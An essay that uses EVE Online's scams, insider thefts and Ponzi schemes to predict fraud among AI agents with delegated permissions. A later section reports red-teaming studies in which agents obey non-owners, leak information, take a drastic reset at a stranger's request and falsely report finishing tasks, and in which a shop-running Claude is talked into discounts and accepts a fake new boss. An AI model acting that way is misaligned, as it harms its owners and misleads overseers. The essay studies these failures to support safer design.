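# What player-run game economies predict about collusion and fraud among AI agents

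## Player-run economies and when they can inform predictions about AI agents

In a player-run economy, players produce, price, lend and trade most goods, and nothing resets between sessions. One of the longest-running is in EVE Online, a space game released in 2003 by the Icelandic company CCP Games (Fenris Creations since 2026). For two decades its players have run markets, firms, investment schemes and military leagues, and many have used them to steal from each other.

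An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal. An agent with a payment account and access to a marketplace can buy and sell goods and negotiate prices in plain text. Markets full of such agents are new, so there is little history to show whether they will defraud each other or fix prices. In game economies, players have long done both, under written rules and with a company logging every transaction. That history helps predict what AI agents will do only where the AI market shares the features of the game that made the fraud or price fixing possible.

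### How EVE Online's economy works

Most large online games run many separate copies of their world. EVE Online runs a single copy for all its players outside China, so ship losses are permanent and a player who cheats someone faces the same population the next day.

CCP decides which items exist and how they perform, but players make nearly all of them. A miner extracts ore from an asteroid, a manufacturer turns it into a ship, a hauler carries the ship to market, and a pilot buys it and eventually loses it in a fight. *The impact of functional and social value on the price of goods* (Hoefman, Bramson and colleagues, 2018) reports 12,709 distinct items that players can trade. The market is a double auction, in which sellers and buyers post the prices they will accept and the software matches them. Players can trade anywhere, but two thirds of all transactions take place in a single hub.

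EVE Online's currency is ISK. Rempel's (2020) undergraduate thesis, *Macroeconomic Conceptualization in EVE Online*, describes how money and goods enter the game through "faucets" and leave through "sinks". Faucets create money or goods, as when a player mines ore or sells goods to a computer-controlled merchant for new ISK. Sinks destroy them, as when players pay taxes and fees or lose ships in battle. In between, players pass money and goods to one another through trading, lending and swindling.

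Players pool their resources in corporations. A corporation's chief executive controls its assets and gives members roles, such as director or accountant, that carry permissions over the shared treasury. Corporations form alliances, the largest of which hold whole regions of space. In the safest systems, a computer-controlled police force destroys anyone who attacks without provocation, but only after the attack has begun, so a quick attacker can still kill the victim. The outer regions have no police, and the police elsewhere do not deal with fraud.

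CCP can see every transaction and change the game's rules. It once stocked a new asteroid belt with far too much zydrine, a normally rare mineral, and the price fell for six months to half its usual level. The developers then altered the game so that refining other compounds yielded less zydrine, according to Scientific American's *What Can Virtual-World Economists Tell Us about Real-World Economies?* CCP meant such interventions to be exceptions. Eyjólfur Guðmundsson, the economist it hired in 2007 to study the game's markets, described the company's philosophy as laissez-faire.

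### The rule on scams

Most game companies forbid scams, but CCP's *A Reminder Regarding Scamming & Charity Events* confirmed that "scamming, confidence tricks and theft are permitted" in EVE Online. Under CCP's *Reimbursement Policy updated*, staff repay a loss only if the server logs confirm that a bug or server fault caused it, so scam victims get nothing back. Kotaku's *Eve Online Scams Aren’t Just Legal, They’re Encouraged* contrasted this with other games, where staff restore stolen goods and punish the thieves. Blizzard, which runs World of Warcraft, acts against any scam it can verify but restores goods only for certain kinds of transaction. It does not restore gold lost in an unofficial casino, for example.

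PC Gamer's *Risk = ISK* describes one of the most common tricks in EVE. A seller announces in a public chat channel that a month of game time is for sale at 1.5 million ISK, but the attached contract charges 1.5 billion. The software carries out the contract as written, regardless of the chat message. Other sellers rely on buyers mistaking gneiss, a type of rock, for a Gnosis, a ship worth about 75 million ISK.

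Although CCP permits scams, it bans any that use a charity as a front, and offenders can lose their accounts permanently. In the "ISK doubling" scam, a player promises to send back at least twice whatever a victim pays in. *Notice concerning scams citing the wallet API* (CCP Falcon, 2015) described scammers who linked to web pages of partly invented payment records, supposedly drawn from the game's own data feed, to make earlier payouts look real. CCP banned scams of that kind. A plausible reading is that the company lets players lie to each other but not counterfeit its records, since every honest trader relies on those too.

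### What stolen ISK is worth

Dollar figures for EVE thefts are usually calculated from the price of game time. CCP sells a token called PLEX for real money, and a player can redeem it for game time or sell it to another player for ISK, so it has a price in both dollars and ISK. If a month of game time costs *d* dollars from CCP and *p* ISK on the player market, a loss of *L* ISK comes to *L* × *d* / *p* dollars. To illustrate with round numbers, if a month costs $15 or 1 billion ISK, a theft of 100 billion ISK comes to $1,500.

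CCP forbids the reverse trade, ISK for cash, but a black market has long existed, and some older dollar figures depend on it. Marketplace's *Online gamers, don't skip Econ 101* (2006) reported that a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' deposits, took 700 billion in game credits. It estimated that the thief could sell them on eBay for about $700,000. Rempel gives about $170,000 for the fraud at a player-run bank called EVE Intergalactic Bank, and suspects that this figure is also based on black-market prices. The two accounts may well describe the same fraud, in which case the dollar estimates for one theft differ by a factor of four.

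Even a careful conversion measures only replacement cost, which is what someone would have to pay to buy that much ISK. The thief gains less than that, because the thief cannot lawfully cash out and selling hundreds of billions of ISK at once would push the price down. The victims' loss also differs from the replacement cost, since most of them earned their ISK by playing and would never have spent that much cash on it. Rempel's estimate of $300,000 to $330,000 for the ships destroyed in the game's most famous battle, the "Bloodbath of B-R5RB", is likewise only a replacement cost.

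Fraudsters in EVE mostly steal things that are useless outside the game, which matters for any comparison with AI agents that handle real money. When thieves can spend what they steal, the motive is stronger, but so is the deterrent, because courts and police take an interest. Second Life, a virtual world whose currency users can exchange for dollars, is closer to that situation.

### Does behaviour in game worlds match behaviour outside them?

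In 2010, Dmitri Williams, a communication scholar at the University of Southern California, proposed a framework he called the mapping principle. It holds that if an online setting is enough like an offline one, tests of human behaviour online can teach something about behaviour offline. Williams did not expect this to hold in general, writing that "it may be that a minority of virtual contexts will map" (quoted in Müller, Ghawi and Pfeffer, 2023, *Reviewing the potentials of MMOGs as research environments*).

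Müller and colleagues also describe two cases that support this caution. One research team had found parallels between how street gangs form and how player guilds form in World of Warcraft, but the model failed when another team adapted it to EverQuest II, a different fantasy game. In the second case, an infectious spell spread by accident through World of Warcraft in 2005, and epidemiologists hoped to learn from it about real outbreaks. But Williams said "the risks do not map", because a player with a virtual plague risks losing some standing in a game, and we can't assume people behave the same way when they might die.

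Economic behaviour in virtual worlds has matched real-world behaviour more closely, at least in simple regularities. *A Test of the Law of Demand in a Virtual World* (Castronova, Bell and colleagues, 2008) reports the cleanest test. The researchers built two identical copies of a small fantasy world, assigned 43 players to them at random, and doubled the price of one health potion in one copy. Over a month, players facing the higher price bought 43.1 percent fewer potions, an elasticity of about −0.43, which is well within the normal range for consumers. However, the sample was small, and the sellers were computer-controlled merchants with fixed prices, so nobody had the chance to cheat or collude.

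Castronova, Williams and others then studied a whole economy, using records of 314 million EverQuest II transactions supplied by Sony, and published the results in 2009. Carlson, in *What Can a Videogame Tell Us About How Economies Work?*, describes their main comparison, between a server of established players and one running the same game only for newcomers. As more gold entered the game, prices rose, as textbooks predict, but they swung sharply. On one server they climbed by more than 50 percent in five months, according to USC Annenberg's *How would a massive multiplayer game respond to an economic collapse?*, and Williams likened such volatility to that of wartime or developing economies. Carlson took the link between gold and prices as proof that the game could stand in for the American economy, but one regularity is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

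Prices do not rise with the money supply in every game. The quantity theory of money starts from the identity *MV* = *PQ*, in which the money supply times the speed at which money changes hands equals the price level times output. If speed and output hold steady, one percent more money means prices one percent higher. Rempel tested this on CCP's published figures for EVE Online from 2012 to March 2020 and found that a one percent rise in the money supply went with a fall in prices of about 0.19 percent and a rise of about 1.25 percent in the money value of output. Rempel attributes this to CCP repeatedly adding content that let players produce more. That may be right, but a regression of this kind cannot establish it. Growth in the money supply went with opposite price movements in the two games, which differ in their rules and in how their operators update them.

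*On the connection between real-world circumstances and online player behaviour* (Belaza, Ryckebusch and colleagues, 2020) compared EVE players from 106 countries to see whether their circumstances were related to how they played. Players from countries with high unemployment bought less and paid lower prices, which would make sense if they were trying to cover their subscription from in-game earnings. But the statistical models linking trading to inflation, exchange rates and unemployment accounted for only 2 to 4 percent of the variation. Players from more violent countries attacked other players less, which is a reason to doubt that a person's conduct in EVE shows how honest they are in the real world.

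Castronova concludes in *Online Behavior is Real* that economic behaviour in virtual environments matches real behaviour at both the small and the large scale. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that people in games respond to prices and scarcity in the usual direction, and the size of the response depends heavily on the game's design. None of these tests dealt with fraud, cartels or misplaced trust. The economist Tyler Cowen also objected in *Scientific American* that virtual economies are one-off events without controls, and that most people in them play for fun, whereas people outside work to live. The potion experiment answers the objection about controls. The difference in motive remains a problem, although Guðmundsson replied that economists had learned useful things from laboratory simulations with stakes of around $50.

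Applying evidence from player-run economies to AI agents also means generalising from people to models, which differ in motives, memory and ease of copying. Experiments on models have their own validity problem, because a model may recognise what is being tested and act accordingly. In a price-fixing experiment, for example, it may simply act out the textbook cartel. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a set of criteria for studies of language-model societies, includes a test for this. The researchers gave six leading models the instructions from published experiments and asked each to name the phenomenon under study and the expected outcome. An experiment failed the "unawareness" criterion if three or more models worked out its intent. Another criterion is that claims about how models' collective behaviour resembles or departs from that of humans need direct comparison with real data. Records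 of what players did in a game economy are arguably such data.

### Four conditions for a comparison

Vili Lehdonvirta argues in *Game Studies* that the term "virtual world" encourages researchers to make false assumptions by treating an online service as if it were a separate planet. In a passage quoted in the blog post *An endless map*, Williams makes the related point that software governs what people can do in these places as much as laws, markets or norms do, so one virtual world is not automatically equivalent to another. AI markets also run on software with particular rules, so it makes sense to compare the rules. Four features of those rules seem to matter most for fraud and collusion.

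Reputation restrains a cheat only if a new identity takes money or effort to get. EVE Online allows up to three characters on an account, and CCP's *End User License Agreement changes coming with EVE Online* allows several accounts per person but requires a subscription for each one played at the same time. An additional character or account, known as an alt, therefore costs between nothing and about $15 a month, at the rate that Belaza and colleagues report, and making it look respectable takes time. In a Sybil attack, one actor uses many false identities to gain trust, votes or influence. An AI market is more exposed to this than EVE if one developer can launch a thousand sellers for the price of the computing, and less exposed if every agent is tied to a verified company.

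Officers of a player-run corporation can steal its shared assets using permissions they legitimately hold. An AI agent with delegated authority, meaning permission to use assets or make decisions on behalf of others, is in much the same position. A comparison of the two should look at how much a single officer or agent can move before anyone else has to approve.

EVE's software also enforces only some agreements. It executes sales exactly but does not hold players to their promises. Rempel points out that a lender in the game can enforce a debt only through social pressure inside a corporation. A market for AI agents could easily have the same split, with payments settling automatically while assurances about quality or later delivery rest on trust, unless the buyer's owner is willing to sue the seller's owner.

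EVE is unusual in how much its operator, CCP, can see compared with how little it undoes. CCP can see everything that happens inside the game, though not what players arrange on outside chat services. It could reverse any trade, but its policy is to leave scams alone. Cases from EVE therefore show what happens when fraud is easy to detect but the operator doesn't remedy it. A company that runs a marketplace for AI agents might do both, but if agents deal across several firms' payment and messaging systems, there might be no easy detection or remedy because no firm would hold the whole record.

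The mislabelled contract shows how a case can yield a prediction. The trick is possible in EVE because the software enforces the contract but not what was said in conversation, the seller can return under another name, and CCP gives no refunds. Suppose AI agents negotiate in free text and then settle through a binding order, in a market where seller accounts are free and all sales are final. The EVE case predicts that some sellers instructed to maximise profit will submit orders at a higher price than they agreed in conversation, and that they will do so less often if the marketplace refunds the difference. The design of the potion experiment would test this, with two copies of the market, the same models, random assignment, and refunds in only one copy. If sellers hardly ever submit such orders, or submit them just as often in both copies, the prediction is false. PC Gamer advises players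 to read contracts carefully before signing, and an AI buyer that checked every order against the conversation would defeat the scam with or without refunds, so the experiment would have to count attempts and successes separately.

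## Infiltration and theft by trusted insiders

In the best-known thefts from EVE Online's corporations and alliances, the thieves used permissions that the victims' leaders had given them or forgotten to revoke, rather than breaking in. The software carried out their orders as it would an honest officer's. CCP, the game's developer, considers such theft fair play, so the victims could not get their property back.

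### How an insider theft works

A thief can usually join a corporation easily, because corporations always need more miners, haulers and pilots. The thief then does useful work for months or years, until the leaders come to rely on it.

Running an alliance of thousands is too much work for one person, so the chief executive hands out roles. EveNews24's *How a single click can destroy trillions* (2017) describes several of them. An accountant can reach the corporation's wallets and assets, and a diplomat manages relations with other alliances. Someone the chief executive trusts with everything becomes a director, a role that includes nearly all the others. Directors can do whatever the chief executive can, except appoint or dismiss other directors.

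A director in EVE can strip an alliance in minutes by making a few transfers and dragging its goods into a personal hangar, whereas outside the game, as EveNews24 points out, a house takes weeks to change hands and cargo takes hours to unload. Stealing a little at a time is riskier, because the first missing item might expose the thief and the chief executive could then withdraw the role. A thief does better to wait for the widest permissions available and use them all at once, preferably while the chief executive is asleep.

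### Four thefts, 2005 to 2023

The Guiding Hand Social Club, a corporation of mercenaries, spent ten months preparing its attack on another corporation, Ubiqua Seraph. According to PC Gamer's *Murder Incorporated* (2005), an anonymous client had agreed to pay one billion ISK for the corpse of Ubiqua Seraph's chief executive, Mirial. The mercenaries infiltrated every level of her corporation. Several sat on its board, and one, Arenis Xemdal, became her most trusted lieutenant. On 18 April 2005 they received a one-word signal. Xemdal helped destroy Mirial's ship and escape pod while the others emptied the communal hangars, which only trusted members could access.

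The Guiding Hand said it stole over 20 billion ISK in money and goods and caused close to 30 billion in total damage, or about $16,500 at the prices of a website that sold ISK for cash. Less than 3 billion of what it stole was money, including 2 billion that the thieves had obtained as a supposed loan. The rest was mostly blueprints and minerals, so tighter control of the bank account would have prevented little of the loss. These are the thieves' own figures, and Mirial did not reply to the magazine.

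Four years later, a defector brought down Band of Brothers, which had dominated the game's wars for years. Its main enemy, an alliance called GoonSwarm, had tried and failed to drive it out of its home region, Delve. According to *The WAR So Far*, Human_Being's forum history of the conflict, Delve was so hard to take because an alliance that had held territory long enough could install devices that moved its own fleets quickly and kept the enemy's largest ships out. Those devices worked only while the alliance legally existed.

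In early 2009 a GoonSwarm recruiter set out to cheat a miner who was looking for a corporation, but took a liking to him and admitted him instead. The miner was an alt of Haargoth Agamar, a director of Black Nova Corp, a member corporation of Band of Brothers. Human_Being says that Agamar had accepted to spy on GoonSwarm. Within days a background check linked the alt to a hostile corporation. Facing expulsion, Agamar revealed who he was and offered to change sides because he liked GoonSwarm's members better. In a conversation quoted in GameSkinny's *EVE Online Rogue's Gallery*, he complained that his colleagues at Black Nova had ignored him until he became a director.

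GoonSwarm's intelligence officers then discovered that Agamar could expel any member corporation from Band of Brothers with immediate effect. Every alliance has an executor corporation, which controls its membership. Band of Brothers' executor corporation held almost no property, but any of its directors could expel members. By Human_Being's account, someone had made Agamar a director by mistake long before.

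*Delve War II Begins* (Svarthol, 2009), a report on CCP's news pages, gives the sequence of events on the night of 5 February 2009. Agamar took more than a dozen dreadnoughts (large siege ships) and emptied Black Nova's wallet, hangars and fuel stores. A character called Arkannen, a director of the alliance's executor corporation, withdrew 500 million ISK from that corporation, expelled every member corporation from the alliance and closed it. Later accounts credit the whole operation to Agamar, and it remains unclear who was playing Arkannen.

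When the alliance ceased to exist, it lost control of its territory, and GoonSwarm registered the name "Band of Brothers" so that its enemies couldn't use it again. Some of the victims suspected that someone had hijacked the accounts, but Engadget's *Further developments in EVE's 'Grand Theft Alliance' drama* (2009) reported no evidence of that. There is no reliable total for the theft, but the loss of ships and money mattered much less than the loss of territory.

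Circle of Two, an alliance of about 4,000 players in 75 corporations, lost far more money. Its leader, gigX, had placed all the alliance's stations under the executor corporation so that no rebellious member corporation could steal one. This gave control of the stations to a few directors, including The Judge, who had worked with gigX for more than five years.

The Judge also sat on the Council of Stellar Management, which players elect to advise CCP, with Aryth, GoonSwarm's spymaster. Council members travelled to Iceland for summits with the company. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *'You will lose both hands'*, Aryth said he had seen The Judge as a mark from their first summit. Kotaku Australia reported that Aryth and a colleague mostly listened to The Judge and consoled him, and let him lead the conversation. Aryth proposed the theft in a Reykjavik restaurant at the end of the third summit. The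 Judge made up his mind on the flight home to Australia.

He carried out the theft on 12 September 2017. As an administrator of the alliance's voice-chat server, he could see when gigX disconnected, and Mein-MMO's *In 1 Stunde alles verloren* reports that he waited until he was sure gigX was asleep. He took more than a trillion ISK in money and goods and handed dozens of stations to the alliance's enemies. The most valuable was a Keepstar, the largest class of station, worth 300 billion ISK, where most members kept their ships. GoonSwarm bought it. Neither side disputed the total of more than 1.5 trillion ISK. Rock Paper Shotgun attributes the transfers to his authority as lead diplomat. EveNews24 attributes them to his position as a director of the executor corporation, which is more convincing because a director could give away the corporation's stations, whereas the diplomat role covers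 only relations with other alliances.

When gigX woke up, he threatened The Judge with real-world violence in the alliance's chat, and CCP banned him permanently. EveNews24's *Circle-Of-Two State of the Alliance Leaked!* (2017) describes a meeting where gigX blamed himself for trusting The Judge so completely. More than 3,500 members left the alliance.

Those members also lost money, since they could no longer dock where their ships were. The game would move their belongings to safety for a fee of 15 percent of their value, but many players panicked and sold to the besiegers at a steep discount instead. The plotters estimated the total damage at 5 trillion ISK. EveNews24's companion article on the damage (2017) put the fees alone at 15 trillion, by multiplying 4,000 members by 25 billion ISK each and taking 15 percent. Its estimate deserves little weight, because the 25 billion was a guess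 made after asking a few members what they owned.

The 2023 thieves held no office when they began. PC Gamer's *EVE Online player uses obscure rule to pull off the biggest heist* reports that the player Sienna d'Orien had founded the corporation Event Horizon Expeditionaries, quit the game in 2018, and later returned still holding 1,000 of the corporation's shares. A partner, Packratt, joined the corporation with a clean account, and d'Orien gave Packratt some of the shares. Under the game's rules, any member with more than 5 percent of a corporation's shares can call a vote for a new chief executive, and whoever gets more than half of the votes cast wins. The two conspirators voted yes, and no other member voted in the 72 hours allowed, so their two votes were enough.

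Packratt became chief executive and made d'Orien a director, and the two dismissed all the other directors. They took 130 billion ISK from the wallet, along with ships and other assets, and valued the total at 2.23 trillion ISK. CCP confirmed the theft but would not comment on its value. Players had already described similar takeovers on Reddit in 2014.

The 2023 theft was about 50% larger in ISK than the Circle of Two theft. The dollar figures are less helpful because they are inconsistent. PC Gamer valued the 2023 theft at $22,300 and the Circle of Two theft at about $10,000. Rock Paper Shotgun's estimate for the Circle of Two theft was twice as high. PC Gamer's figures also imply different exchange rates, with a billion ISK worth $10 in the 2023 theft but less than $7 in the Circle of Two theft.

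### Are such collapses inevitable?

In *The EVE upset*, the game designer Raph Koster called the fall of Band of Brothers "completely inevitable". He starts from players' need for safety. Large groups protect newcomers better, so they attract more of them, a process network theorists call preferential attachment. In its simplest form, a newcomer's chance of joining a group equals that group's share of all players. Early leads then compound, leaving a few very large groups and a great many small ones.

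Koster then borrows the finding that networks that grow this way survive the random loss of members very well, because most members connect only a few others. To break one up, an enemy has to remove its hubs, the few points through which many members connect. Hubs are hard to remove by fighting, so in Koster's view a giant falls when its leaders grow careless or when an enemy wins one of them over. He thought CCP should want this to happen, because a war game with a permanent winner is dull. In another game, Shadowbane, players got bored after single guilds came to own whole servers.

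The argument shows that losing a hub would be very damaging, but not that every alliance will lose one. It also conflates hubs who have many friendships with hubs who have formal power. Agamar's power came from a rule that let any one director of the executor corporation expel everybody, not from holding thousands of friendships together. If the game had required two directors to agree, the alliance would have been much harder to destroy, even with the same friendships.

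A simpler argument comes closer to inevitability. Suppose *n* people can each wreck an alliance alone, and each has a probability *p* of turning against it in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

If an alliance has ten directors and each has a 1 percent chance of betraying it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 percent over five years and 63 percent over ten. If wrecking the alliance required two directors to betray it in the same year, the five-year risk would drop to about 2 percent. The 1 percent figure is only an illustration, but requiring two traitors instead of one greatly reduces the risk whenever the annual chance of betrayal is small.

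Spying on its own rarely brought an alliance down. Svarthol (2008), in *A Galaxy of Spies*, called espionage rampant and reported that one mercenary group claimed to have infiltrated many of the major alliances. The group may have exaggerated to advertise its services, but those alliances were still running. In 2007 a hacker sold an enemy alliance access to GoonSwarm's private leadership forum, and GoonSwarm still conquered that enemy within months. A GoonSwarm director told Svarthol in 2009 that his side usually used its spies for long-term advantage. A director of the executor corporation is more dangerous than a spy who can read the leaders' forum and give the enemy an edge in the next battle, because the director can end the alliance in one night.

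After the betrayal, Band of Brothers' members regrouped as an alliance called KenZoku, and Koster agreed in the comments under his own essay that they would remain a powerful social group. KenZoku gave up its last territory on 16 June 2009, according to Imperium News, an outlet on GoonSwarm's side. In the comments there, one reader quotes a fleet commander who says that thousands of players spent months destroying Band of Brothers' bases, and that GoonSwarm's spymaster had little to do with it. EveNews24 (2020) also disputes the spymaster's version, in which one betrayal decided the war. Everyone in this dispute has a side, but the four months between the betrayal and the loss of the last territory suggest that the betrayal removed the defences and ordinary fighting completed the defeat. By early 2010 some of the old member corporations had returned in a new alliance that was fighting GoonSwarm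 for Delve.

Circle of Two also survived its collapse. It had shrunk to 441 members within weeks of the theft, but fourteen months later Twilight Winter (2018) interviewed a member about the alliance's affairs in *The State of CO2*. Koster was right that large alliances accumulate people who can wreck them. The damage depends on what each of those people can do alone and on whether the members stay together afterwards.

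### Defences and what they cost

Most corporations relied on background checks. Recruiters asked each applicant for a key that let them read the applicant's account records. A Ten Ton Hammer column on infiltrating alliances describes the checks that one victim, Veritas, should have made before admitting the pilot of a capital ship, one of the game's largest types. Veritas could have asked the pilot's former corporations for references or searched the forum where players sell characters. Either might have revealed that the character had a new owner.

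These checks require applicants to give up their privacy. In a thread on CCP's forum, *What do you usually check before accepting a new char*, one player answered, "Everything. Zero privacy." The recruiter who had asked believed that recruiters could no longer see the other characters on an account, where an applicant's alts would show up, because CCP had retired the old keys. A corporation leader writing for EveNews24 (2019) also tried three tools that players' guides commonly recommend and could not get any of them to work properly.

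A background check also covers only the past. It might have caught the Guiding Hand's agents or Packratt, who joined to steal, but it could not have caught Agamar or The Judge, who were loyal when they joined and changed their minds later.

Splitting up permissions deals with that problem. EveNews24 argues that if The Judge had been only an accountant, he could still have stolen a trillion ISK but could not have given away the stations. But an alliance that gives each officer only one or two roles needs more officers, and someone with the right role may not be available when needed.

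In January 2010, the GoonSwarm alliance missed the upkeep payments on part of its territory and lost several systems. *GoonSwarm Corporate Expulsions Lead To Supercarrier Death* (Svarthol, 2010) reports that only three people could have moved the money to the right account, and all three were absent. Members demanded that one of the three, alliance leader karttoon, resign. In early February someone expelled over 100 corporations from the alliance and took between 300 and 500 billion ISK, and members blamed karttoon. The alliance had given access to so few people that nobody was available to pay the upkeep, and one of those few could apparently still empty the treasury.

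Another defence was to keep less in one place. EveNews24 suggested that Circle of Two should have locked most of its money in a wallet that only the chief executive could open, and spread its ships over several stations under different officers. The Guiding Hand went further. Its members owned every ship individually, so an infiltrator had no shared property to steal. That suits a small group of old friends, but an alliance that wants a Keepstar has to pool its money and give somebody control of it.

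Delays helped only when someone was watching. The game makes a corporation wait 24 hours between removing members' roles and expelling them, so Agamar could not immediately expel his fellow officers from Black Nova. The game imposed no such wait on expelling a corporation from an alliance. The 2023 shareholder vote stayed open for three days, and any active leader could have voted no in that time.

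Counter-intelligence could make the damage worse. GoonSwarm's leaders feared that Band of Brothers was about to detect Agamar, so they had him do as much harm as possible immediately instead of leaving him in place to pass on information. An organisation that suspects an officer therefore does better to remove the officer's permissions before investigating.

EveNews24 said it had no real solution, because the game gives alliances no way to require a second leader's approval. Designers of a market for AI agents can build in such a requirement.

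### AI agents that hold permissions

Anyone who gives an AI agent an email account, a wallet or control of a computer is delegating in much the same way gigX did. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examined what can go wrong with six agents, some running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the rest on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Each agent had its own virtual machine, email account, lasting memory and access to a chat server. Each also had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

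In one case, a researcher asked an agent she did not own to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after some pressure it offered to reset its whole email setup, asked her twice whether to go ahead, and did so. The reset cut the agent off from its mail, and nobody had verified that the secret was gone. The agent took care to get confirmation before doing something drastic, but it asked the researcher when it should have asked its owner.

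In eleven case studies by Shapira and colleagues, agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and were vulnerable to impersonation. The researchers point out that a displayed identity is not the same as verified authority. Several agents also reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

Aryth turned The Judge over three summits, and The Judge knew whom he was betraying. The researcher subverted the agent in a few days of conversation, and the agent only had to misjudge whose instructions it should follow. That makes an agent easier to subvert than a human officer. Vetting is also even less useful for agents, because one with a perfect record may still follow the next stranger who asks in the right way.

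The study shows that these failures happen but not how often. The participants were trying to cause them and also recorded attempts that failed. The researchers had given the agents unrestricted control of their machines and had ignored the agent software's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly.

In Project Vend in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with real money and ordinary customers. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, most of them Anthropic employees, over the office chat system. Because setting prices was Claude's job, customers could talk it into discount codes and free goods without hacking anything, and the shop lost money. When an employee questioned the discounts, Claude announced that it would end them, but within days it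 was offering them again.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools for tracking stock and customers, and they had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic also added another agent as chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, and the business became more profitable. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were versions of Claude, so an appeal that worked on one was likely to work on the other. Employees also persuaded the shopkeeper that a vote had made one of them its chief executive. Something similar happened to Event Horizon Expeditionaries, although d'Orien's vote was valid.

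The calculation about ten directors assumed that they turn independently. Human officers have different friends and grievances, but two copies of one model may well respond the same way to the same message. If they do, requiring both to approve adds little protection. Using a human reviewer or a different model as the second approver would add more.

### Which losses should come from authorised actions

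The evidence supports the prediction that AI agents able to move shared money or property without anyone else's approval will lose most value through actions they had permission to take. They should lose less through broken software that lets an attacker get past a permission check. An investigator can classify a loss by asking whether the system would have carried out the same instruction from the rightful owner. If so, the action was authorised, even if it was unwise.

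The most common losses of this kind will probably be refunds, discounts and payments to persuasive strangers, and most are likely to be small. The largest will probably come from changes of control, such as adding an administrator, transferring an account or accepting a new boss, because these hand over everything at once, as they did at Band of Brothers and Event Horizon Expeditionaries. Software flaws are likely to matter more where agents have tight spending limits, or where a flaw in one payment system exposes every account that uses it.

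EVE's record probably overstates the share of authorised theft. CCP repays losses that it can trace to a bug using its logs, so thefts that depend on bugs leave fewer victims and are less likely to become famous. An AI market may have no operator to repay such losses. The prediction also assumes that most agents can act alone. If companies routinely require a second approval for large transfers, authorised losses should fall and software flaws should cause a larger share of the remaining losses.

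Incident records from such markets could settle whether the prediction holds. It fails if most of the value lost by agents with sole control of shared funds was lost through bypassed permission checks. An experiment could test the reasoning behind the prediction by giving identical shops to identical agents and requiring approval for large refunds and changes of control. In some shops, the approver would be a copy of the same model, and in others it would be a different model or a person. If a copy prevents as much loss as a person does, the analogy with EVE's directors is closer than Project Vend suggests.

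## Ponzi schemes and player-run banks

EVE players also handed their personal savings to other players who promised to invest the money and pay interest. The only help CCP gave these bankers and fund managers was a data feed of in-game records. Some of them planned to steal the deposits from the start, while others seem to have meant well but lost the money. Depositors could rarely tell the two groups apart until withdrawals stopped.

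### Currin Trading

The fullest description of such a fraud comes from the player who ran it. In *Currin Trading* (James 315, 2006), he recounts how he read about the Guiding Hand theft and set out to steal more ISK in less time, working alone. He admits to being a liar and clearly enjoys telling the story, but he reports his failures in as much detail as his successes.

He offered to repay any investment after two weeks with 15 to 20 percent interest, though he had no business behind the offer. Anyone could look up how old a character was, so he created one named Currin Trading in January 2006 and waited two months before contacting anyone. He also built a website that made the firm look older, with back-dated announcements that included one about Hurricane Katrina with a link to the Red Cross. Another claimed that vandals had forced the firm to close its message board, to explain the lack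 of old posts. He also used the site to warn readers about scams and tell them to distrust anyone offering higher returns.

He then published a ledger of dozens of invented accounts worth billions of ISK. He gave each a code name based on something lying around him, such as A-Cheese or D-Telephone. The code names supposedly protected investors' privacy, but they also prevented anyone from contacting another investor. As real investors joined, he added their accounts among the fakes in alphabetical order.

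He stayed off the game's forums, where he expected sceptics to expose him. He noted the names of about 2,000 players, many of whom he had seen passing through busy systems, and wrote to them one at a time by in-game mail. A target could not see who else had received the offer or how they had replied. Nobody invested for more than a week. Before anyone did, someone posted a warning on the forum claiming that friends had lost money.

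The first deposit, of about two million ISK, arrived on 23 March. About 5 percent of the people he contacted invested. Most began with a test deposit of between 1 and 50 million ISK, which he repaid with the full 20 percent. One investor sent 10 million, got back 12 million, and then sent 100 million. Repayment of a test deposit is weak evidence that a fund is honest, because a fraud hoping for a larger deposit would repay it too. He also learned to predict who would invest. People who demanded specific evidence, such as references from established players, never did, while people who asked how they could trust him usually did, even though he answered that there was no way to verify the firm.

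By late May, one investor, whom the author calls Morty, accounted for nearly two thirds of the money. The author secretly moved Morty's repayment dates back by two days in the ledger. Morty did not notice, and soon agreed to leave everything invested until September.

To recruit faster, the author stopped keeping his investors apart. He announced a lottery with a prize of 1 billion ISK, which existing investors could enter free by posting in a forum thread. He told them the starting time in advance, so satisfied customers filled the thread and buried the sceptics' posts. He chose a winner from an established corporation with many members. The number of active investors rose from the fifties to over ninety, and investors' corporation colleagues began to join. The scheme had taken about three months to reach 10 billion ISK. It reached 15 billion a week later and 29 billion a week after that.

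When the scheme reached about 30 billion ISK, CCP permanently banned his account for "trial abuse", although it was not a trial account. He suspected that CCP had meant to ban an impostor who was using similar names. More than a week later CCP admitted the mistake and lifted the ban, but by then he had missed so many payments that he considered the scheme dead. He writes that just before the ban he had decided to refund everybody, which nobody can check, and that losing the money for a week made him want to keep it. He kept the ISK and used his confession to expose a larger rival.

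### When the organiser gains most by stopping

At 20 percent a fortnight, an investor who reinvests everything for a year (26 fortnights) is owed 1.2^26, or roughly 115, times the original deposit. On a deposit of 1 billion ISK, the organiser owes roughly 115 billion.

Reinvestment costs the organiser nothing at the time, because only withdrawals use up cash. Let *B* be the total that investors have in the scheme at the start of a fortnight, *w* the share of their matured money that they withdraw, and *D* the new deposits that arrive. Over the fortnight the organiser's cash changes by

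*D* − 1.2*wB*

An organiser who wants to steal as much as possible should stop when this falls to zero. Suppose new deposits run at a steady 10 billion ISK a fortnight and investors withdraw a quarter of whatever matures. The organiser's cash peaks at about 23 billion after the fourth fortnight. In the fifth, withdrawals overtake new deposits, and in the tenth the scheme cannot pay. An organiser who stops at the peak keeps about 23 of the 40 billion that investors have put in and has never missed a payment, so investors should expect a well-run fraud to have a perfect payment record.

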